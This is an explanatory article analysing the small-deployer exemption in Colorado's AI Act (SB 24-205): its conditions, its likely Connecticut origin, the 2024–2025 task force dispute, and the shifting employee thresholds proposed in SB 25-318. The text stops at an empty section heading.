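# The Colorado AI Act's exemption for small deployers and the proposals to widen it

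## What the 2024 exemption covered and who could use it

The Colorado AI Act, formally Senate Bill 24-205, was a state law about businesses that make or use artificial intelligence for important decisions about people. It was meant to protect Colorado residents from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differential treatment or impact on a protected group that results from using an AI system. In *The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act*, a policy brief for the Future of Privacy Forum, Rice, Lamont and Francis (2024) described it as the first comprehensive US law on high-risk AI. Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 17, 2024, with a start date of February 1, 2026. The legislature later moved the start to June 30, 2026, then repealed the Act in May 2026, before it took effect.

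Section 6-1-1703(6) of the Act exempted small businesses that used AI from three duties if they had fewer than 50 full-time equivalent employees (a count that combines part-time jobs into full-time ones) and met several conditions about the AI system and its data. Because of the repeal, no business ever relied on the exemption and no court ever interpreted it, so several questions about its wording never got an official answer.

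### Who counted as a deployer

The Act divided responsibility between developers and deployers. A developer was a business that made an AI system or substantially modified one. A deployer was a business that used a high-risk system, whether it had built the system or bought it.

A system was high-risk if it made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in making one. A decision was consequential if it significantly affected a person's access to education, a job, a financial service, an essential government service, health care, housing, insurance or legal help, or the terms on which they got it. A "substantial factor" included any AI-generated score, prediction or recommendation about a person that a business used as a basis for such a decision, so a human's final approval did not take a system outside the Act.

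Colorado's AI Act could apply to a business of any size. As Rice and colleagues point out, state privacy laws usually apply only to businesses above some threshold of revenue or data, and the Act had no such threshold. A landlord with two employees and a subscription to a tenant-scoring service was therefore a deployer. A bakery that used a chatbot to draft its menus was not a deployer, so it needed no exemption.

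Only the state attorney general could enforce the Act, and a violation counted as an unfair trade practice. Individuals could not sue under the Act, but it did not affect their claims under other laws, including civil rights law.

### The duties it lifted and the duties it left

As signed, Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* set out deployers' duties in section 6-1-1703 and one more duty in the next section.

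| Provision | What a deployer had to do | With the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| 1703(1) | Take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable algorithmic discrimination | Still owed |
| 1703(2) | Run a risk-management program | Lifted |
| 1703(3) | Complete impact assessments, keep the records, and review each system every year for discrimination | Lifted |
| 1703(4) | Notify people before a decision; after an adverse one, give reasons, a chance to correct data, and an appeal | Still owed |
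| 1703(5) | Publish a website statement about its high-risk systems | Lifted |
| 1703(7) | Report algorithmic discrimination to the attorney general within 90 days of discovering it | Still owed |
| 1704 | Tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious | Still owed |

The three duties the exemption lifted concerned governance and paperwork. A risk-management program was a written, regularly updated policy that named the principles, processes and staff a deployer used to find and reduce the risk of discrimination. It had to be reasonable given both a recognized standard, such as the AI framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the deployer's size and complexity. A small business that did not qualify for the exemption could therefore have justified a fairly light program.

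The rules for the impact assessment were more prescriptive. For each high-risk system, or group of comparable systems, the deployer had to describe the purpose, the discrimination risks and what it had done about them, the input data and outputs, any data it had used to customize the system, the performance metrics, the transparency measures, and the monitoring after launch. It had to repeat the assessment every year and within 90 days of a substantial modification, and keep the records for three years after it stopped using the system. It also had to state on its website which high-risk systems it used, how it managed the risks, and what information it collected.

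Subsection (3) also required deployers to check each year that a system was not causing discrimination, and exempt deployers were excused from the whole subsection. They therefore had to report any discrimination they discovered but had no specific duty to look for it. The duty of reasonable care presumably required some checking, but it is unclear how much a ten-person firm with no data staff would have had to do.

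Exempt deployers still had to give all the notices required by subsection (4). For a business that rejects many applicants, these were arguably the more laborious part of the Act, since they were required for every decision. Before the decision, the deployer had to tell the person that it was using a high-risk system, what the system was for, and how to contact the deployer. After an adverse decision, it had to state the main reasons, including how much the system had contributed, what type of data it had processed, and where the data came from. The person could correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible. The pre-decision notice also had to include instructions for finding the deployer's website statement, even though an exempt deployer did not have to publish one.

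The exemption also affected a deployer's two legal defenses differently. A deployer that complied with section 1703 earned a rebuttable presumption that it had taken reasonable care, so the attorney general would have had to prove otherwise. Since subsections (2), (3) and (5) did not apply to an exempt deployer, it could apparently earn the presumption with the notices and reports alone. The Act offered a separate defense to businesses that found and fixed their own violations, but only if they otherwise complied with a recognized risk-management framework. A small business that had relied on the exemption and written no risk-management program would have struggled to use this second defense.

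### The conditions

Every condition had to hold when the deployer put the system into use and "at all times" while it stayed in use.

The exemption was limited to businesses with fewer than 50 full-time equivalent employees, so a business with exactly 50 did not qualify. Rice's *Colorado AI Act Two-Pager Cheat Sheet* gave the limit as "50 or fewer full-time employees", which is off by one and omits "equivalent". The longer brief by Rice and colleagues correctly has "fewer than fifty" but also omits "equivalent", which could have misled more businesses than the off-by-one error. A restaurant group with 40 full-time and 30 half-time workers has 55 full-time equivalents and would not have qualified, although only 40 of its employees are full-time. A shop with 80 half-time workers has 40 full-time equivalents and would have qualified. The Act did not define "full-time equivalent" or specify whether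 to count seasonal workers, staff outside Colorado or the staff of a parent company.

The exemption also did not depend on how many people the system affected, so a ten-person firm that screened 50,000 applicants could have qualified. Rice and colleagues contrast this with AB 2930, a California bill from the same year, which would have exempted deployers from the impact assessment only if they had fewer than 25 employees and their tools affected fewer than 1,000 people a year.

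The own-data condition barred the deployer from using its own data to train the system, but the Act defined neither "train" nor "own data". Typing an applicant's details into a tool to get a score is not training on any ordinary understanding, while fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a customer's records, plainly is. The wording does not settle whether a business would have lost the exemption by moving the cut-off score after studying its past hires, or by pasting examples of successful employees into the instructions it gives a general-purpose model. Both steps use the deployer's data to shape the results without retraining a model.

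A related condition on learning after purchase required the system to be one that "continues learning based on data derived from sources other than the deployer's own data". This covered a case the own-data condition could miss, in which a vendor collects inputs and outcomes from all its customers and uses them to update the product. The deployer would have trained nothing itself, but it would still have lost the exemption because the system was learning from its data.

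The phrasing is odd, though, because many products do not "continue learning" from any source after sale, and under a literal reading their users would have failed the condition. That reading would have denied the exemption for a tool that never changes, which is the simplest case, and granted it for one that keeps changing on other people's data. The more sensible reading is that *if* the system went on learning, it had to learn from data other than the deployer's own. A court would probably have agreed, but this was not certain.

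The deployer also had to keep to the intended uses that the developer had disclosed. A business that bought a résumé screener and used it to choose tenants would have lost the exemption. The exemption cited the developer's statement under section 6-1-1702(2)(a), but in the signed Act that statement covered "reasonably foreseeable" uses and known harmful or inappropriate ones. The developer disclosed intended uses under the next paragraph. The mismatch looks like a leftover from an earlier draft, since the bill as introduced had "intended uses" in paragraph (2)(a). The condition also made the deployer dependent on the developer's disclosure, without which it would have had trouble showing that it had kept to the intended uses.

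Finally, the deployer had to make available to consumers any impact assessment that the developer had completed and given to it, as long as that assessment contained substantially the same information as the deployer's own would have. This was a weak substitute for the deployer's own assessment, because developers had to supply the documentation deployers needed for an assessment, as far as feasible, but did not have to write one. If the developer supplied no assessment, the small deployer still qualified for the exemption, and consumers received none.

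### A worked example

Suppose the Act had taken effect and a property manager with 30 full-time equivalent employees had bought a tool that scores rental applications. Leasing staff look at the score before they accept or refuse an applicant. The tool is high-risk because the Act counts housing decisions as consequential and the staff use the score as a basis for them. The manager is a deployer because it uses a high-risk tool.

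The exemption would have applied if the manager used the tool as sold and the vendor did not update it with the manager's data. The manager would then have needed no risk-management program, impact assessment or website statement. It would still have had to take reasonable care and tell applicants about the tool before deciding. If it refused an applicant because of the tool, it would have had to give the applicant the reasons, a chance to correct errors and an appeal. If it learned that the tool was discriminating, it would have had to tell the attorney general within 90 days. Applicants would have been entitled to see any suitable impact assessment the vendor had supplied. If the tool included a chatbot for applicants, the manager would have had to tell them it was an AI, unless this was obvious.

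Suppose that in the second year the manager lets the vendor tune the tool on the manager's own records of who paid late and who faced eviction. The manager still has 30 employees, but it no longer meets the own-data condition, so all three lifted duties would have applied again. Its impact assessment would have had to include an overview of the kinds of tenant data used in the tuning.

The manager might also have become a developer. Under the Act, a deliberate change that created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination was a substantial modification, and whoever made one took on developer duties as well, as Rice and colleagues note. Eviction records that fall more heavily on one ethnic group could easily create such a risk. It is unclear whether the manager or the vendor would have "made" the change when the vendor did the technical work on the manager's data. As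 a developer, the manager would have owed a developer's duty of care but only modest extra paperwork, because a developer that supplied its system to no outside deployer did not have to produce the documentation meant for deployers.

Suppose instead that the manager never shares its records but keeps hiring. It would still have been exempt at 49.5 full-time equivalents, but at 50 it would have needed the program, the assessment and the website statement for this tool and any other high-risk system it used, even though the tool had not changed.

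The Act contained no grace period for either event and no clear way to regain the exemption. A manager that shrank from 50 employees to 48 would again have met the headcount limit, but it would not have met it "at all times" while the tool was in use. On a strict reading, it would have had to stop using the tool and deploy it again to qualify.

### Where the clause came from

Legislators added the exemption in the four weeks after Senator Robert Rodriguez introduced the bill on April 10, 2024. The Senate passed the bill on May 3 and the House on May 8, according to the bill history in FastDemocracy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). As introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) applied the requirements for a risk-management program, an impact assessment and a public statement to deployers of every size. Size was only one factor in whether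 a program was reasonable, and one that the attorney general or a district attorney could weigh when deciding whether to let a business fix a violation before taking it to court.

The exemption likely came from Connecticut's Senate Bill 2, sponsored by Senator James Maroney. Colorado's bill closely followed the Connecticut bill, which went through the same change slightly earlier. The committee version, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2024), listed the deployer's duties without any exception for small employers. The Connecticut Senate adopted amendments on April 17 and April 24 (FastDemocracy, 2024), then passed the bill on April 24 by a party-line vote of 24 to 12, over Governor Ned Lamont's objections (Connecticut Public, 2024). The next day, *Senate Approves Sweeping AI Legislation* (2024), a bulletin from the Connecticut business lobby CBIA,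 described a "new exception" for employers with fewer than 50 full-time equivalent employees that did not train the system on their own data.

Colorado's bill also followed Connecticut's in other changes. Both bills at first had a start date of July 1, 2025. By late April, the Connecticut bill's start date was February 1, 2026, according to *Connecticut Senate Bill 2 Two-Pager Cheat Sheet* (Rice, 2024), and the signed Colorado Act had the same date. Both bills also first defined high-risk systems by how a developer had built and marketed the product, and later by what the system did in use. These parallels don't prove that Colorado copied the exemption, but it would be strange if this one clause had come from somewhere else.

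Maroney explained that small businesses with limited resources often use "off-the-shelf" AI products such as hiring tools. This accounts for most of the conditions, which together describe a business that buys a finished product and uses it as the seller intended. Colorado may have narrowed the exemption, however. According to CBIA, the Connecticut version spared small employers all the reporting and notice duties, as well as enforcement. In Colorado, exempt businesses still had to give the notices and meet the duty of care, and they remained subject to the attorney general's powers.

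The Connecticut bill stalled in the House that spring, and only Colorado enacted the clause. The Connecticut Business & Industry Association had already complained that the Connecticut text left "training" undefined, and that hiring software would need tuning on an employer's own data to be useful, which would put the employer outside the exception. Colorado's legislators passed the same condition two weeks later, also without defining "training."

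## The task force's dispute over small businesses, 2024 to 2025

On the day he signed the Act, Governor Polis asked legislators to change it. In his signing statement, quoted in Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill*, he complained of a "complex compliance regime" with only "narrow exceptions for small deployers". According to The Sum & Substance's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024), his administration had wanted Senator Rodriguez to replace the bill with a task force. Rodriguez got the bill passed anyway, and the legislature created a task force in a separate bill.

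About 200 technology executives and investors then protested to the state (The Colorado Sun, 2024). In an open letter on June 13, 2024, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and Rodriguez, the Act's sponsor, promised to revise the Act before it took effect (Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez, 2024). They wrote that businesses feared "prohibitively high costs". They proposed to focus regulation on developers and spare "smaller companies" that use AI inside third-party software. They also promised to consider further help for innovation, "especially for early-stage companies".

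Those two promises conflict. An early-stage technology company is often a developer, so moving duties from deployers to developers could leave it worse off. The letter did not give a headcount or mention the existing exemption.

Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties nonprofit, told The Colorado Sun that the proposed changes would "completely neuter the law". He also objected that the three officials had announced the changes before the task force, which included labor and consumer members, had met.

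### Who sat on the task force

The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1468* (2024) gave the task force 26 seats. Four went to legislators, one to the attorney general and one to the state's chief information officer, and the last two could send designees. The other 20 went to appointees from fields or interests including labor, civil liberties, disability, schools, law enforcement and finance. One of those 20 seats was for an organization representing both small deployers and small developers, although the Act treated the two groups very differently.

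Rodriguez chaired the task force, and Representative Brianna Titone was vice chair. The industry members included Jon Nordmark of the AI company Iterate.ai, Seth Sternberg of the home-care company Honor, and Luke Swanson of the shopping app Ibotta. Other members included Scherer, Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports, Anaya Robinson of the ACLU of Colorado, and Tatiana Rice, whose policy brief on the Act had appeared in July. The task force met six times between August 29, 2024, and January 31, 2025. The newsletter Byte Back described a split between a coalition of public interest groups and an industry coalition.

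### Why exempt small deployers at all

The closest thing to a sponsor's explanation of the exemption is Senator Maroney's remark about small firms with limited resources and off-the-shelf tools, but he was talking about the Connecticut bill. In his reported comments, Rodriguez defended the Act's duties in general, which he thought modest: a notice, a risk assessment, and a report if something went wrong. Any further explanation of the exemption is inferred from the Act's text.

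The headcount limit makes sense if compliance has fixed costs. An impact assessment covers the same topics whether a firm screens 40 applicants a year or 40,000, so the smallest firms are likely to pay the most per employee or per decision. The own-data condition makes sense if a buyer knows less about a tool than its maker does. A dental practice that licenses hiring software, for example, cannot inspect the data used to build it.

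The arguments from knowledge and cost favor different businesses. A hospital chain with 5,000 staff may know no more about how a purchased tool works than the dental practice does, so the argument from knowledge would also excuse many large buyers. The argument from cost would also excuse small developers. The exemption required businesses to meet both tests, so it was narrower than either argument alone would suggest. Several later proposals in effect extended one of the two arguments.

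The argument from knowledge also has a problem. Rice and colleagues contrast it with the approach of the Federal Trade Commission, which in 2023 brought a case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for using off-the-shelf AI without adequate testing or monitoring. Rite Aid was not a small business, but the case illustrates how a buyer can do harm with a product it did not build. The buyer is also usually better placed than the vendor to see how the product treats the buyer's customers.

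### The case for wider relief

Local founders put their case at the task force's meeting on October 21, 2024, and The Colorado Sun's *Task force talks revisions to Colorado's controversial artificial intelligence law* (2024) called the discussion the most heated of the day. Nordmark said that Iterate.ai's customers use its technology to build and train their own systems. He thought the company would have to know everything its customers did in order to comply, which it could not afford even with 100 employees. Liz Giorgi, who runs Soona, a 110-person company that makes product images, said she had no lawyer on staff. She had asked three attorneys whether enhancing photographs of a medical device with AI counted as a health care service, and received three different answers.

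Both companies were well above the 50-employee limit. The Sum & Substance's *Business leaders plead for changes in state's new AI law* reports that Nordmark also asked for a higher threshold, but gives no figure. The threshold would have had to more than double to cover Soona. Raising it would not have relieved Iterate.ai of any developer duties, because the exemption covered only deployers. A company in its position needed the other change some members sought at the January hearing, extending the exemption to developers.

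Giorgi's difficulty was different, because she did not know whether the Act applied to her product at all. Even under a wider exemption of the 2024 kind, she would have needed to find out, since exempt deployers still owed notices and a duty of care. One task force member answered her question with "No". Scherer said after the meeting that the founders "kept talking about things that the law does not cover". He had a point about the particular examples, but a firm outside the law may still have to pay three lawyers to find that out.

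Sternberg said big technology companies could support the Act calmly because they had "1,000 compliance people", while their small competitors were "existentially scared for their lives". Microsoft and IBM both spoke fairly well of the Act that day. IBM's Ryan Hagemann agreed that smaller firms would need many more resources to set up internal governance, but he expected other states to pass similar laws and thought small firms would have to make the investment anyway. Rodriguez was less patient. He called the legal presumption that protected businesses which complied a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and asked how the Act could still be too burdensome.

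The trade associations gave small businesses less prominence than the founders did. On December 20, Champoux's *Proposals to Improve SB24-205* (2024) presented the requests of the Colorado Technology Association, TechNet and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce. The "key proposals" were narrower definitions, a chance to fix violations before enforcement, an end to mandatory self-reporting, and a change that would turn consumers' appeals into reports to the attorney general. "Small business exceptions" appeared later, without a number, in a list of matters "subject to further review". The accompanying draft, the Colorado Technology Association's *Proposals to Amend SB 24-205 as Enacted* (2024), began by redefining algorithmic discrimination as a violation of existing anti-discrimination law. Changes like these would have helped companies of every size, which may be why associations with large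 members put them first.

### The case for narrowing it

Thirteen labor, consumer and civil rights groups instead asked policymakers to eliminate "the many loopholes" that excluded consumers, workers and companies from the Act, in a joint letter published by the Consumer Federation of America (2024). The letter did not name the small-deployer exemption, but the groups criticized it in slides they prepared for the task force, the Public interest coalition's *Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205)*. They objected that the exemption "sweeps too broadly" and that its 50-employee cutoff was far above those in other civil rights, labor and consumer protection laws. They also argued that a firm should not qualify if it used AI decision systems on a large number of consumers.

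The comparison with other laws is partly right. The federal ban on job discrimination in Title VII of the Civil Rights Act applies to employers with at least 15 employees, although the Family and Medical Leave Act starts at 50. But employers below Title VII's cutoff are exempt from the ban itself, and a high cutoff is easier to defend when it exempts employers from paperwork than from a ban on discrimination.

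The groups' better argument was that people often do not know a company has used an automated system to judge them, and that the company has reasons not to tell them, because such systems are unpopular and disclosure invites scrutiny. The slides cite New York City's law on AI in hiring, which in effect let employers decide whether their tools were covered, and which companies had "almost totally ignored". Colorado's exemption still required notice to applicants but removed the website statement and the written assessment, which a journalist, a union or the attorney general could have used to look for a pattern across many applicants.

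The coalition did not propose a replacement for the figure of 50 or say how many consumers would be a "large number". It did give a number in another proposal in the same slides, which would have let a business fix a violation before enforcement only if the violation was inadvertent, affected fewer than 100 consumers and was not reasonably discoverable. Neither side raised the own-data condition in its slides, even though Connecticut's main business lobby had attacked the same wording eight months earlier.

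Industry opposed any tightening. Chamber of Progress, a technology association, told the task force in *Implementation and potential modification of SB 24-205* (2025), a letter dated 2025 but evidently written in December 2024, that adding covered entities so close to the start date would be "a recipe for chaos". The argument applies only loosely to the exemption, because small deployers were already covered entities, exempt from some duties. But tightening the exemption would still have given them new duties to prepare for, and they had the fewest staff to do it.

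### Tiers, or a test of impact

Byte Back reports that at the final hearing on January 31, 2025, some members asked to extend the exemption to developers, and others warned that this could undermine accountability. Their concern was presumably that if the developer were exempt as well as the deployer, a small landlord could buy a scoring tool from a small vendor, and neither would have had to assess in writing whether it discriminates.

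One member proposed exempting no companies and applying certain requirements in tiers based on company size. This would have made the increase in requirements at 50 employees less abrupt. But the members, who could not agree on one cutoff, would have had to agree on several, and tiers based on headcount would still treat a ten-person firm with 50,000 applicants as small.

Titone was concerned about that last case. She said the law should be based on a company's impact, regardless of its size. Her example was Pied Piper, the fictional startup in the television comedy *Silicon Valley*, which has few employees and millions of users. The principle is sound, and Rice and colleagues likewise observe that a business's size may not reflect how complex or risky its AI system is. But a startup with a product like that would usually be a developer, and the 2024 exemption did not cover developers. Pied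 Piper is therefore a better argument against extending the exemption to small developers than against keeping it for small deployers.

A test of impact can be hard to apply because a business usually knows how many people it employs, but may not know in January how many applicants it will screen by December. The number of people affected is also a poor measure of how serious each decision is. A landlord who refuses housing to 30 families may do more harm than a lender that misprices 3,000 small loans. The California bill of 2024 combined the two tests, requiring both a small staff and a small number of people affected. Titone's reported remarks did not include a formula.

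In May 2025, Weiser testified on the bill that followed the task force. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318* (2025), he proposed ending deployers' duty to do impact assessments and considering such a duty for developers, with an exemption for startups and for companies "under a certain size". The exempt startups would have raised no more than $10 million, earned no more than $5 million in revenue and existed for five years or less. He argued that the existing duties on deployers would create a "massive enforcement challenge" for his office. His proposal extends the argument from knowledge to large buyers, which would also get relief, and applies the argument from cost to developers.

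### Outside evidence on costs and cutoffs

Compliance costs may plausibly fall hardest on small firms, but the figures that the Act's critics have offered do not measure this. The Reason Foundation's *Governor Polis signed Colorado's restrictive AI law but supports a federal moratorium* cites an estimate by Will Rinehart, in a post for the American Enterprise Institute, that a similar California measure aimed at larger businesses would cost about $20,000 per company in the first year. If every company paid that sum, it would come to $2,000 per employee at a firm of ten and $20 at a firm of 1,000. But the dispute is over whether every company would pay the same, which the estimate does not show.

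An August 2025 report by the Common Sense Institute (2025), a Colorado think tank, estimated that the Act would result in a loss of roughly 40,000 jobs in 2030 across six sectors that use AI. This is weaker evidence than the number suggests, because the report assumed that the Act would raise those sectors' production costs by 1 percent and did not break the result down by size of firm. More usefully, it cites research that found fewer venture capital deals and about half as many new mobile apps after the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, took effect. The drop in apps is consistent with fixed costs that deter newcomers, but it is much more relevant to startups that build software than to a property manager that buys it.

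The other claim is that firms stay below a cutoff to avoid the duties above it. Good evidence for this comes from France, where many labor regulations begin at 50 employees. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), by the economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen, found an unusually large number of French firms just below that cutoff.

Colorado's cutoff would probably have had a smaller effect than France's. The French rules apply to employers generally, while the Colorado duties applied only to businesses that used a high-risk system. A firm about to make its fiftieth hire could have gone ahead and avoided the duties by giving up the system.

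### The February 2025 report

The Colorado AI Impact Task Force's *Report and Recommendations* (2025) sorted the proposed changes to the Act into four groups, from apparent consensus to "firm disagreement". It put the question of whether to "retain, minimize, or expand" the small-deployer exemption in the last group, along with the duty of care and the definition of "substantial factor". The members said they were unable to make substantive recommendations on these issues, but they thought agreement was achievable on reworking the Act's other lists of exemptions.

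The final hearing did not change how the task force classified the small-deployer exemption. A January 30 draft, the Colorado AI Impact Task Force's *Final Recommendations* (2025), already listed the exemption under firm disagreement, in the same words as the final report. The draft listed trade secrets and the attorney general's rulemaking as areas where consensus looked achievable, but the final report listed both under firm disagreement.

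Part of the reason was that neither side treated the exemption as a separate question. The public interest coalition had warned in its slides that many of the provisions industry disliked were already compromises, and that if legislators reopened them, labor and consumer groups would push for changes in the other direction. Any concession on small businesses therefore depended on what each side could get on definitions, disclosure and enforcement. The task force recommended that the talks continue and left the size threshold to the legislature.

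## Senate Bill 25-318 and its falling employee thresholds

Senator Rodriguez and Representative Titone introduced a bill to amend the Act on April 28, 2025, nine days before the legislative session ended. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25-318* (2025) would have delayed most of the Act's duties from February 1, 2026, to January 1, 2027. It would have widened the small-deployer exemption in some ways and narrowed it in others. The bill raised the headcount limit tenfold, then lowered it in two steps, and changed which duties the exemption lifted.

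### The thresholds

| Period | A deployer could be exempt if it had |
|---|---|
| From January 1, 2027 | Fewer than 500 employees |
| From April 1, 2028 | Fewer than 250 employees |
| From April 1, 2029 | Fewer than 100 employees |

The bill counted full-time equivalent employees "worldwide", which made clear that staff outside Colorado counted. The final limit was 100 employees, twice the 2024 figure. Firms with 50 to 99 employees would have gained a lasting exemption, and firms with 100 to 499 a temporary one.

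The bill set no employee limit for March 31, 2028, because the limit of 500 applied "before March 31, 2028" and the limit of 250 began on April 1. It left the same gap a year later. A court would most likely have treated this as a drafting mistake, but since a deployer had to qualify "at all times" while it used the system, a literal reader could have argued that every exempt deployer lost its exemption on that day.

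The bill also had a longer gap at the start, which looks harder to explain. Deployers would have had to begin giving notices, corrections and appeals on May 1, 2026, but nobody could have met the new headcount test until January 1, 2027. For those eight months, even a ten-person firm would have owed duties that the bill was meant to remove. The attorney general could not have started enforcing the law until January 2027, and the bill did not specify whether he could then have pursued earlier violations.

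### What an exempt deployer would have owed

| Duty | Exempt deployer, 2024 Act | Exempt deployer, 2025 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care | Owed | Repealed for everyone |
| Risk-management program | Lifted | Lifted |
| Impact assessment and yearly review | Lifted | Apparently owed |
| Notice before a decision | Owed | Owed, in more detail |
| Reasons after an adverse decision | Owed | Owed, within 30 days |
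| Correction and appeal | Owed | Lifted |
| Website statement | Lifted | Lifted |
| Report of discrimination to the attorney general | Owed | Repealed for everyone |

The entry on impact assessments is uncertain because the bill's clauses seem to conflict. The bill appears to strike assessments from the list of duties lifted for small deployers, and the Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25-318 Fiscal Note* (2025), a nonpartisan summary, mentions only disclosure and appeal requirements when it describes that relief. But another clause still made the assessment subject to the exemption. Exempt deployers also still had to pass on any suitable assessment from the developer, which makes most sense as a substitute for writing their own. Either the drafters meant to restore the duty and missed these clauses, or they struck assessments from the list by mistake.

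The employee threshold would have mattered little to many businesses because of a separate change unrelated to size. The program, the assessment, and the correction and appeal duties would have applied only where an AI system made the decision or was its "principal basis", meaning that no human was meaningfully involved. Meaningful involvement meant giving real consideration to the data or the output and having authority to change or influence the outcome. A lender with 5,000 employees could have avoided those duties by having loan officers with that authority give each score real consideration. For a business that did this, the small-deployer exemption would have removed only the website statement requirement.

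The bill would also have narrowed the right to appeal for everyone. People could have appealed a decision only if it was based on incorrect personal data or on unlawful information or inferences. They could not have appealed if the decision had a preset deadline or if someone else had already filled the only opening.

Exempt deployers, however, would still have had to give notices, and the notices would have become longer. A small landlord would have had to name the product and its developer, explain which aspects of a person's life the tool evaluated and how, and describe the roles of the tool and the staff. The bill would have barred deployers from using any tool for which they could not make these disclosures accurately. A deployer with no data staff would have needed the vendor's help to comply.

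### The own-data condition and corporate groups

The bill extended the own-data condition to cover training by the developer as well as the deployer. A business could no longer have argued that it stayed exempt when it handed over its records and the vendor did the training. A deployer could also have lost its exemption if a vendor trained on its records without telling it. The bill still did not define "train".

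The sponsors kept the odd condition about a system that "continues learning" from other sources. But they fixed the mismatch over intended uses by changing the developer's statement to cover "intended" rather than "reasonably foreseeable" uses.

The bill also limited the exemption for subsidiaries that belonged to a "unitary business", roughly a group of companies that operate as one economic enterprise. The whole group's staff counted toward the threshold if another company in the group supplied the tool or paid any part of its cost. If the subsidiary chose and paid for its own tool, only its own staff counted. The rule fits the argument from cost, because a parent that supplies the tool can usually supply the paperwork too. Groups might have found it easy to avoid the rule by having the subsidiary pay for the tool, as long as no other company in the group supplied it.

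### The separate exemption for hiring

Employers that used a system only to recruit or hire outside candidates would have had a broader exemption, covering all of section 6-1-1703, including the notices. It would have applied to employers of any size from April 2026, then only to those with fewer than 500 employees from April 2027, fewer than 250 from April 2029 and fewer than 15 from April 2030, with the same one-day gaps before each step. The final figure matches the cutoff in Title VII.

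*Proposed Amendments to the Colorado AI Act*, by the law firm BCLP, called this perhaps the most impactful of the changes, because so many human resources departments use such tools. *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan's column for the privacy association IAPP, called the choice somewhat unusual, since hiring has been the most scrutinized use of AI. During the first year, this section would not have required a company with 50,000 employees to tell applicants in Colorado that it was screening all of them with AI, though existing discrimination law would still have applied.

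Employers also would not have had to meet the own-data condition to use the hiring exemption. They would still have had to keep to the intended uses, pass on the developer's assessment and meet the condition on continued learning. So an employer could apparently have had a tool tuned once on its past hires and remained exempt. This is an obvious way for old bias to get into a new tool, and the bill would not have required an exempt employer to assess that risk in writing.

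### Relief for young developers

The bill also offered developers a limited exemption, which MultiState's *Colorado Proposes Narrowing of Landmark AI Law* (2025) describes as covering technical disclosures and public summaries. To qualify, a developer had to have less than $10 million in outside investment, have less than $5 million in annual revenue, and be less than five years old. Weiser proposed the same limits in his testimony.

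It also had to stay within a yearly limit on consequential decisions that deployers made with its systems. The limit was 10,000 decisions from April 2027, 5,000 from April 2028 and 2,500 from April 2029. The relief ended in March 2030. Unlike the other tests, this one measured impact, as Titone had wanted, and her Pied Piper example would have failed it easily.

The bill counted decisions made in the preceding calendar year, so a developer would not have had to forecast them. But the developer would have needed its customers to report how many decisions they had made. A vendor with 40 landlords as customers, each judging 300 applications a year, would have reached 12,000 decisions and exceeded even the first limit.

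The bill put no such limit on deployers, who could still qualify for their exemption however many people they screened.

The two kinds of relief could also have worked against each other. A young developer would not have had to give its customers some of the technical documentation they needed for their longer notices, although it would still have had to provide, as far as feasible, whatever they needed for an impact assessment. A small business that bought from such a developer might have been unable to write an accurate notice, and without one it could not lawfully have used the tool.

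### Four firms under the Act and the bill

Suppose four firms each use a purchased tool to score rental applicants. Their staff numbers never change, and they meet every condition other than headcount. One is a subsidiary with 30 employees that belongs to an integrated group of 5,000 and gets the tool from its parent.

| Firm | 2024 Act | Bill, from January 2027 | Bill, from April 2028 | Bill, from April 2029 |
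|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 employees | Not exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| 180 employees | Not exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Not exempt |
| 300 employees | Not exempt | Exempt | Not exempt | Not exempt |
| 30-person subsidiary | Probably exempt | Not exempt | Not exempt | Not exempt |

The Act did not mention parent companies, so probably only the subsidiary's 30 employees would have counted. Under the bill, the subsidiary would have lost the exemption from the first day. If it had bought and paid for the tool itself, it would have been exempt throughout.

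The exemption's value to each firm would have depended on how the firm used the score. For the firm with 180 employees, the only new duty in April 2029 would have been the website statement if leasing staff read each file and could overrule the tool. If the tool rejected applicants on its own, the firm would have needed a risk-management program and would have had to offer corrections and, in some cases, appeals. It would apparently have needed the impact assessment all along.

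If the tool screened job applicants instead of tenants, the firm with 300 employees would have been exempt from the whole section until the end of March 2029, and the firm with 180 until the end of March 2030. The 80-person firm would also have had the hiring exemption until the end of March 2030, then relied on the ordinary small-deployer exemption and started giving notices. The subsidiary would have had the hiring exemption only until the end of March 2027.

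### How many firms the thresholds covered

Almost every employer in Colorado is small by these standards. The U.S. Small Business Administration's *2025 Small Business Profile*, which uses Census Bureau data for 2022, counts 131,895 firms in the state with 1 to 19 employees and 15,006 with 20 to 499. Together they make up 97.5 percent of employers but have only 48.6 percent of employees.

The profile has no break at 50 or 100, so the shares below those limits can only be bracketed:

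| Limit | Share of employer firms | Share of employees |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 50 | Between about 88% and 97.5% | Below 48.6% |
| Fewer than 100 | Between about 88% and 97.5% | Below 48.6% |
| Fewer than 500 | 97.5% | 48.6% |

Firms with 20 to 499 employees are about 10 percent of employers. Raising the limit from 50 to 500 employees could have helped only some of them, because those with fewer than 50 already qualified.

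The effect of the higher limit would have varied by industry. In real estate, rental and leasing, 11,983 firms have fewer than 20 employees and only 410 have 20 to 499, so it would have changed little for property managers. Hotels and restaurants have 2,818 firms with 20 to 499 employees, the most of any industry listed.

These Census figures are rough guides because they count people rather than full-time equivalents, and most of the firms probably use no high-risk system. They also don't measure how many people a firm could harm, since the Act protected applicants and customers as well as staff.

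### The reception

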